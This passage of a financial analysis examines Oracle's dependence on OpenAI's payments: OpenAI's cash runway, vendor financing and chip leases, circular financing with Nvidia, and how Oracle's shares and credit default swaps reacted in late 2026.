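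A rough calculation suggests OpenAI will need more money around late 2028. If investors have paid in all the money from March, the two fundraisings have brought in $133 billion. After using up $85 billion in 2026 and 2027, OpenAI would have $48 billion left, plus whatever it held before. In July, it told investors to expect negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $85 billion leaves $193 billion for the last three years, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, the $48 billion would last about nine months.

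OpenAI can therefore probably pay its bills through 2027, but it will need new money during 2028. The date is approximate because the forecasts come from different months. Still, it falls after OpenAI's large payments to Oracle are due to begin and close to the half-year when Oracle expects its own free cash flow to turn positive.

OpenAI could raise cash by going public, which it plans to do in 2027. Its rival Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed in November 2026, and the same amount would cover OpenAI's cash needs for about another year and a half. But two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at less than the $1.25 trillion valuation it is now seeking unless market sentiment improved quickly.

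Oracle would also have to compete with OpenAI's other cloud providers for that money. OpenAI has $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Microsoft disclosed early in 2026 that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. If OpenAI ran short of cash, it would have to choose which providers to ask for a delay.

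### Oracle's statement of confidence

In the February 2026 post that denied any effect from the Nvidia deal, Oracle said it remained "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments". The venture capitalist Alex Kolicich called this "literally bank-run language", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*. Such assurances can raise doubts, as when a bank announces that its deposits are safe.

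Shareholders sold, but the cost of insuring Oracle's debt fell by 17% the same day. The two groups may have been reacting to different news. Oracle had just announced that it would raise part of its money by issuing shares, which protects lenders at shareholders' expense.

Oracle was right about OpenAI's fundraising in the short term, since the $122 billion round followed in March. But the slow progress of the much smaller round in November better reflects OpenAI's current ability to raise money, and it gives less support to Oracle's confidence.

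### If OpenAI pays late or takes less

Neither Oracle nor OpenAI has disclosed what Oracle could do if OpenAI broke the contract, whether OpenAI must pay for a minimum amount of computing, what it would owe for canceling, or whether it has put up any collateral.

If OpenAI falls short, Oracle's most practical remedy is to rent the computers to someone else. Its management says it can move AI capacity from one customer to another within hours, according to *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. Finding a customer who wants that much capacity would take longer. Demand was strong in June, when customers were using 97.5% of Oracle's GPUs and had renewed 92% of expiring GPU contracts, according to Moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*.

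Whether Oracle could find other customers for OpenAI's capacity would depend on why OpenAI was in trouble. If it had lost users to Anthropic, Anthropic or its cloud providers might want the capacity. If spending on AI had fallen generally, Oracle would be competing for customers with every other owner of idle chips. There are early signs of a weaker market. In December, The Information ran a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates alongside its story *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Chollet had pointed to rising GPU prices as proof of demand.

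Oracle has itself warned investors that a large customer's failure could leave it with years of commitments for data centers it doesn't need, and that it might be unable to rent them out on acceptable terms.

If OpenAI took a quarter less computing than planned in a year when it owed Oracle $60 billion, Oracle would lose $15 billion of revenue but still have to pay for most of the buildings and chips. The lost revenue would equal half of the $30 billion of free cash flow Oracle is aiming for in fiscal 2029. If Oracle rented out the spare capacity at a 30% discount, the loss would shrink to $4.5 billion.

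A late payment would do less lasting damage but could come at a worse time. At the $30 billion a year in Oracle's 2025 filing, missing a quarter's payments would leave Oracle $7.5 billion short. Oracle should have roughly $10–20 billion to spare at the end of 2027 if its sites open on time or slightly late, so it could cover one missed quarter, but a second would use up most or all of that money.

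OpenAI has a strong reason to keep paying for computers it already uses, because it can't run ChatGPT without them. It could more easily ask Oracle to postpone capacity that hasn't opened yet. With enough notice, Oracle could delay buying the chips, but it would still owe rent on the buildings.

### How supplier credit and chip leases work

In the simplest form of vendor financing, a manufacturer delivers servers to Oracle and Oracle pays months later. Oracle owns the servers in the meantime and can start renting them out. According to capefearadvisors, Oracle raised a net $3.3 billion in fiscal 2026 through short-term financing tied to its capital expenditure. This credit helps only while new bills replace the old ones. Between June and August 2026, Oracle's capital expenditure minus large prepayments was $17.1 billion, but its net cash outlay was $18.0 billion, which implies that it repaid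 about $0.9 billion more of this financing than it took on.

A lease can spread a cloud company's chip costs over years. A financing company, often created for a single deal, raises money from investors and buys the chips, paying the manufacturer in full at once. It owns the chips and leases them to the cloud company, which installs them and pays rent. The financing company uses the rent to repay its investors. When the lease ends, the cloud company may return the chips, keep renting them or buy them, depending on the contract.

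If a financing company bought $10 billion of chips and wanted an 8% return over four years, it would charge about $3.0 billion a year, assuming the chips were worthless afterward. The cloud company leasing them would pay $12.1 billion in total rather than $10 billion, but it wouldn't need the $10 billion at the start. Doug Kehring, then Oracle's finance chief, said on Oracle's December 2025 call that leased chips and chips supplied by customers would let the company "synchronize our payments with our receipts". That works if the customer pays on time, but Oracle still owes the rent if the customer stops paying.

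Campbell reports in *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips* that SpaceX will lease Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in this way. Apollo and Goldman Sachs were still negotiating that deal, now worth about $44 billion, in October 2026 and announced its pricing on 20 November. Oracle announced the same day that its vendor financing was in place, but did not say whether it would own or lease the equipment.

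Delayed bills and leases both fall outside Oracle's funding cap because Oracle sells nothing to investors. Oracle owes a delayed bill to its supplier, and in a lease the financing company sells the debt while Oracle signs a rental contract. Oracle could lease $10 billion of chips, the same amount the cap allowed it to raise from new debt, without breaking its promise.

The cap is a poor measure of how much Oracle will owe. S&P counts certain leases as debt, so Oracle could stay within the cap and still move closer to a downgrade.

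Supplier credit is also connected to the bond market. Nvidia has lined up half a dozen financial firms, including Blackstone, Apollo and Goldman Sachs, to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure purchases, according to Campbell's *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia’s $500 Billion Financing Pitch*. If such firms became nervous about Oracle, the company could lose access to new chip leases just as its bonds became harder to sell. Existing agreements would offer some protection, though they may require Oracle to keep meeting conditions such as a minimum credit rating.

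If supplier credit fell short, Oracle could first use its spare cash. After that, it would have to either break its promise on fundraising, or buy fewer chips and deliver computing power later. Oracle calls its further talks with vendors optional, but its plan depends on the supplier credit it already includes.

### When customers pay for the chips

Customer prepayments and customer-provided hardware protect Oracle better, because the money comes from the company that wants the computing power.

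| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | When Oracle pays for them | If the customer stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed bill | Oracle | Months after delivery | Oracle still owes the supplier |
| Lease | The financing company | In rent, over several years | Oracle still owes the rent |
| Customer prepayment | Oracle | At purchase, with the customer's money | Oracle has chips it has already paid for |
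| Customer-provided hardware | The customer | Never | Oracle has a building to fill but no chip debt |

Customers who provide their own hardware also bear the risk that newer chips will make it obsolete. If a customer prepays instead, Oracle keeps that risk but already has the cash. Oracle received $16.0 billion in large prepayments between June 2025 and August 2026, and none in the two fiscal years before that. It records interest expense on them, as it would on a loan.

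Oracle has made these arrangements a normal part of its AI contracts. In March 2026, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said they allowed Oracle to keep expanding "without any negative cash flow", Fortune reported. He must have meant only the new contracts, because Oracle's free cash flow for the quarter was minus $11.5 billion. Oracle signed $67 billion of AI infrastructure contracts in the following quarter, and in most of them the customer prepaid or supplied the hardware, according to Moomoo. In September, Oracle reported more than $30 billion of further contracts that would not increase the capital it had to raise.

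These contracts probably do little to protect Oracle if OpenAI falls short. In its June results, Oracle (2026) attributed most of the growth in its backlog between December 2025 and May 2026 to contracts in which customers funded the chips. OpenAI had signed its main contract months before that period. It may have agreed to prepay since then, but a company using up $45 billion a year has little cash to spare. Meta could prepay far more easily, so the contracts probably protect Oracle mainly against customers that are already likely to pay.

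The arrangements also leave Oracle with the building, which it must keep renting long after a five-year customer has removed its chips.

### Circular financing

Critics of the AI build-out argue that some of its demand comes from companies paying one another. *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) reports that analysts see a risk in circular financing, in which chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers fund each other's expansion.

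Nvidia sells chips to Oracle and rents computing power from it, and it also invested in OpenAI's March funding round. OpenAI can therefore use Nvidia's money to pay Oracle for computing, and Oracle can use that money to buy more Nvidia chips. Nvidia and Oracle would both report revenue even if no one outside the three companies had bought anything.

In July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly in talks to guarantee a $250 billion loan for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company in which OpenAI had invested $500 million, would develop the 10-gigawatt site. The loan would cover OpenAI's lease and some construction costs but not the chips, which could bring the project's total cost above $500 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Nvidia was also considering financing $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases.

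Under such a guarantee, Nvidia would have to repay the lenders if OpenAI couldn't. Lenders could then lend money they might not risk on OpenAI alone, and OpenAI could order more chips. But if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would have to pay out on the guarantee and would lose one of its largest customers.

Oracle already plays a similar role at its own campuses, where banks lend against its promise to pay rent. It expects to cover that rent with money from OpenAI, and its credit rating is one notch above junk. Nvidia would be taking on this kind of risk to sell more chips.

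Circular financing also makes Oracle's customer and suppliers more likely to fall short together. If OpenAI's sales disappointed, it might pay Oracle less. Nvidia would sell fewer chips and its stake in OpenAI would lose value, so it might be less willing to help Oracle finance equipment.

Supporters of the build-out reply that real demand and binding contracts back these deals. Manufacturers of aircraft and other expensive equipment have long helped customers pay for it, which is sound if those customers later earn enough. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although they count some sales differently. Oracle said in September that demand for AI computing was still growing faster than supply.

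The share of OpenAI's spending that its own customers cover is a better test of the objection than busy computers or signed contracts. A GPU rented with investors' money is as busy as one rented with users' money, and a contract doesn't help if the customer can't pay. OpenAI will spend about $80 billion in 2026, of which $35 billion (44%) will come from revenue and $45 billion from its cash. Its forecasts for 2027 would raise the share covered by customers to 72% of about $145 billion.

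If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027 and it still spent $145 billion, it would need $95 billion from investors or lenders, nearly five times the funding round it is now struggling to complete. It would probably cut spending instead, and its Oracle contract is one of the largest expenses it could reduce.

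## How shares and bonds reacted

Shareholders welcomed Oracle's funding cap in October but sold when Oracle began raising money under it. The shares rose 10.7% to $144.54 on investor day, 28 October. By the close on 2 November, the day Oracle launched its $20 billion sale, they had fallen 17.5% to $119.22. They regained about a quarter of the loss the next morning.

The sale added only 3% to Oracle's share count, so dilution can't explain most of that fall. *Oracle Rallies 6%* (Moadel, 2026) quotes Rob Oliver, an analyst at Baird, as saying the sale "seems to be exactly what they previewed" and reports that he wasn't sure why investors were so alarmed. Sceptics pointed to the interest on the new notes and to Oracle's negative free cash flow. Neither was a surprise by itself, but investors had just learned that lenders wanted as much as 8.65% a year from a company with an investment-grade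 rating.

| Date | Oracle share price | Change | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | $144.54 | +10.7% on the day | Investor day |
| 2 November | $119.22 | −17.5% from 28 October | Launch of the $20 billion sale |
| 3 November, morning | $125.81 | +5.5% from the previous close | Sale priced the evening before |
| 10 November | $117.98 | −6.2% from 3 November | |
| 11 November, during trading | $128.46 | +8.9% from the previous close | |
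| 13 November | $125.35 | −2.4% from 11 November | Start of a market-wide slide |
| 20 November | $101.19 | −8.5% on the day | Statement a minute after the close |
| 20 November, evening | about $104.50 at the peak | +3.3% from the close | First trading after the statement |
| 23 November | about $113.60 | +12.3% on the day | Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia |
| 4 December | – | −7.8% on the day | Reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue goal |

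The slide after 11 November made the timing of the sale look good for Oracle. At the closing price on 20 November, Oracle would have had to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same $10 billion. Investors who had paid $116 a share were down almost 13% in less than three weeks, which may make them more cautious if Oracle asks them for money again.

### The market fall before the statement

Oracle's shares fell in each of the seven sessions to 20 November and lost 19.3% in the last week, according to Ehsan's *Oracle Stock Is Now Down Almost 70% From its Peak* (2026). They closed at a one-year low on 18 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Falls to a Fresh One-Year Low of $113.89* (2026). On 20 November they had their lowest close since December 2023, 69% below their record of September 2025.

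The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, also fell for seven sessions in a row, and the last week was one of its worst since the 2008 financial crisis. AI stocks saw the heaviest selling. Nvidia had lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, earlier in the month, and high interest rates were making borrowing for data centers more expensive. Investors also worried that a Democratic Congress would regulate AI companies more strictly.

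On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, the Nasdaq Composite 5.3%, an index of chipmakers 10.7% and Nvidia about 14%, according to 金融界's *AI融资压力缓解的信号! 甲骨文重磅官宣OpenAI大单履约资金落实，盘后股价强劲反弹* (2026). Oracle fell 8.5%, more than the broad market but less than the chipmakers. Its decline over the year was more specific to the company, since even after that week the S&P 500 was up 2.3% for the year, while Oracle was down 48%.

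### What the first evening showed

Trading on the evening of 20 November is the best measure of the effect of Oracle's statement alone, because it was the only trading after the statement and before Musk's post and Huang's return. At their highest point that evening, Oracle's shares were up 3.3%, Dina reported, while 金融界 put the gain at about 3.5%. Few shares change hands after hours, so a small number of buyers can move the price a long way.

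A 3.3% rise added about $10 billion to Oracle's market value of $315 billion, recovering a little over a third of what shareholders had lost during the day. The rise was smaller than the shares' average daily fall that week, which was about 4%. On 11 November, the shares had risen 8.9% during trading (Hupp, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Stock Price Up 8.9%*), without any statement about OpenAI's funding.

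### Separating the statement from the rally

On the next trading day, Monday 23 November, Oracle's shares rose 12.3%. *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia's CEO* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the gain to Oracle's announcement. But the wider market rose too, with the S&P 500 up 4.7% on its best day since April 2025 and the Nasdaq Composite up 6.5%. Nvidia gained 31.5% after its board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO.

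Oracle's shares usually move further than the S&P 500 in both directions, so subtracting the index's gain from Oracle's, which leaves 7.6 percentage points, overstates the statement's effect. On 20 November, the shares fell 2.3 times as far as the S&P 500 and 1.6 times as far as the Nasdaq. If they had risen in the same proportions on the 23rd, they would have gained 10.4–10.8%, leaving only 1.5–1.9 points to attribute to the statement and any other news about Oracle.

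One day is a weak basis for such a ratio. If rumors about Oracle's funding had deepened its fall on the 20th, the ratio would be too high and the estimate would understate the statement's effect. Another test is to compare how much of the previous week's loss each company recovered on Monday. GE Vernova sells power equipment to data-center builders and Caterpillar sells them construction machinery, and shares in both had fallen sharply.

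| Company | Fall in the week to 20 November | Rise on 23 November | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 19.3% | 12.3% | about 52% |
| GE Vernova | nearly 13% | 8.2% | about 55% |
| Caterpillar | 15% | 7.2% | about 41% |
| Nvidia | nearly 23% | 31.5% | all of it |

Oracle's shares recovered about the same proportion of their loss as GE Vernova's, and the US market as a whole also regained just over half of its loss. By this comparison, Oracle's shares moved roughly as they would have without a statement. The rally returned them only to about their 18 November close, which was a one-year low at the time.

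CoreWeave's business is closer to Oracle's AI business than either of those manufacturers' is, and its shares rose 22.3% on the 23rd. They had also risen 7% on the morning of 3 November, slightly more than Oracle's, although Oracle had just completed a sale. CoreWeave is smaller, more indebted and more dependent on Nvidia, so its shares tend to swing more, and their larger gain doesn't prove that Oracle's statement had no effect.

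No comparison of this kind can settle the matter, for two reasons. First, Huang's return was also news about Oracle, because Oracle and OpenAI both depend on Nvidia and a more stable Nvidia makes Oracle's plan safer. Part of the apparent market effect may therefore reflect better prospects for Oracle.

The other is that Oracle may have moved the market. Stock futures were already pointing to a recovery on Monday before the news about Huang, according to the Associated Press. 金融界 argued that Oracle's statement mattered to chip suppliers because it made them less likely to lose orders for lack of funding. If that helped to lift other AI stocks, subtracting their gains from Oracle's would understate the statement's effect. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jim Cramer credits Oracle's stock deal gain for the broad market rally* (2026) reported that the television commentator had suggested something similar on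 3 November. But he offered no evidence beyond the timing. A 31.5% jump in the shares of one of the largest US companies on 23 November is a much simpler explanation for most of that day's rally.

Any effect of Musk's warning on prices is even harder to identify. He posted on a Saturday, and AI stocks rose sharply when trading resumed. His post may have limited the gains, or investors may have ignored it.

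The evidence is consistent with the statement adding perhaps one to three percentage points to Oracle's share price on Monday, but does not support crediting it with the whole 12.3% gain. Oracle's shares fell 25.9% in the month to 28 November, according to *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026). If that fall is measured from the investor-day price, the shares were at about $107 and had lost roughly half of Monday's gain.

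### Lenders were not reassured

The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose after the statement, which suggests that lenders did not take it as proof that Oracle was safer. The table shows the yearly cost of five-year credit default swaps in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The figures come from more than one data provider, so small differences between them may mean little.

| Date, New York time | Cost of insuring Oracle's debt |
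|---|---|
| 23 November | 339 |
| 24 November | 356 |
| 25 November | 377 |
| 3 December | 364 |
| 4 December | 385 |

The record spread on Oracle's credit default swaps was only 198 basis points in mid-July, just after S&P cut the company's rating, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. The rough method that gave a 16% chance of default over five years in early August gives about 27% at 385 basis points. According to Duprey, the trade publication International Financing Review reported that the swaps implied a rating deep in junk territory, although all three agencies still rated Oracle investment grade.

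Lenders to most other large companies stayed fairly calm. During the S&P 500's fall of nearly 10%, the average credit spread on investment-grade bonds rose by 11 basis points, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose by 38 basis points in the two days after the share rally. Swaps and bonds differ, but general nervousness about corporate debt can't explain so wide a gap.

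Worry about AI borrowers in particular explains more. Swap spreads for CoreWeave, Nvidia and Oracle all set records on 25 November, according to 东方财富网's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026). CoreWeave's rose by more than two percentage points during the day, the largest increase on record. SpaceX's reached 296 basis points, even though it had $93.5 billion of cash and $65.5 billion of total liabilities at the end of its first quarter as a public company. Nvidia's shares had soared two days earlier on Huang's return, so its shareholders and lenders were also moving in opposite directions.

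Shareholders and lenders can react differently without either group being wrong, since a renewed AI boom would enrich shareholders but pay lenders nothing extra. AI-related debt issues had reached $705 billion by late November, EconoTimes reported. A lender who already holds a lot of that debt may buy insurance just to reduce the risk, which would raise the price of that insurance even if nobody had changed their mind about Oracle.

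Oracle's statement also covers a much shorter period than the swaps do. The funding plan runs to May 2028 at the latest. A five-year swap bought in November 2026 runs until late 2031, so more than two-thirds of its term falls after the plan ends. A lender could believe all of the statement and still worry about whether OpenAI will be paying its bills in 2030.

The yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47% on 4 December, BriefTea reported. That was almost as high as the top rate Oracle had agreed to pay a month earlier on notes maturing as late as 2046. To yield that much, a five-year bond paying 7% a year would have to sell for about 94 cents on the dollar. Higher yields make it more expensive for Oracle to refinance its debt, or to borrow more if the plan falls short.

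### Funding, delivery and payment

The day after the statement, Ehsan argued that if Oracle's claim was true, investors could stop asking whether the company could pay for the expansion. They would still have to ask whether Oracle could build and power the sites on time and whether OpenAI would pay for them over five years, which a funding announcement could not settle. He thought the share price implied that much of the $664 billion backlog might never become free cash flow.

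Most Wall Street analysts expected Oracle's shares to rise sharply. Their average target was $236.18, 133% above the close on 20 November, though it probably included some outdated targets because analysts often take weeks to revise them after a sudden fall. The shares were already cheap by their own standards before the worst of the selling. On 2 November they traded at 14 times expected earnings, compared with a five-year average of 21, and the investment bank Jefferies had recently named Oracle among the more attractive AI stocks, according to Moadel.

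Ajay Rajadhyaksha and Amrut Nashikkar of Barclays expected the industry's problems to make the build-out "slower and more selective rather than derail it", the Associated Press reported. Unless customers and lenders chose Oracle's sites over others, that outcome would be harder on Oracle than on companies that pay for data centers out of their profits, because Oracle's funding plan depends on new sites producing revenue by early 2028.

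Duprey was more negative and preferred SpaceX's shares to Oracle's for a retirement portfolio, mainly because SpaceX has more cash than liabilities. He also criticized Oracle for giving no date for positive free cash flow, but Oracle had already given one in October and repeated it in the November statement. His point about the balance sheet is still valid, since Oracle had $36 billion of cash and $236 billion of total liabilities at the end of August.

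Trading on 4 December partly supported Ehsan's view of what still worried investors. After reports that OpenAI was on course to miss its fourth-quarter revenue goal, Oracle's shares fell 7.8% and the cost of insuring its debt rose by 21 basis points. A wider fall in AI stocks may explain some of this. But Oracle's shares fell more than twice as much as they had risen on the evening of the statement, and the news was about OpenAI's revenue, not Oracle's funding.
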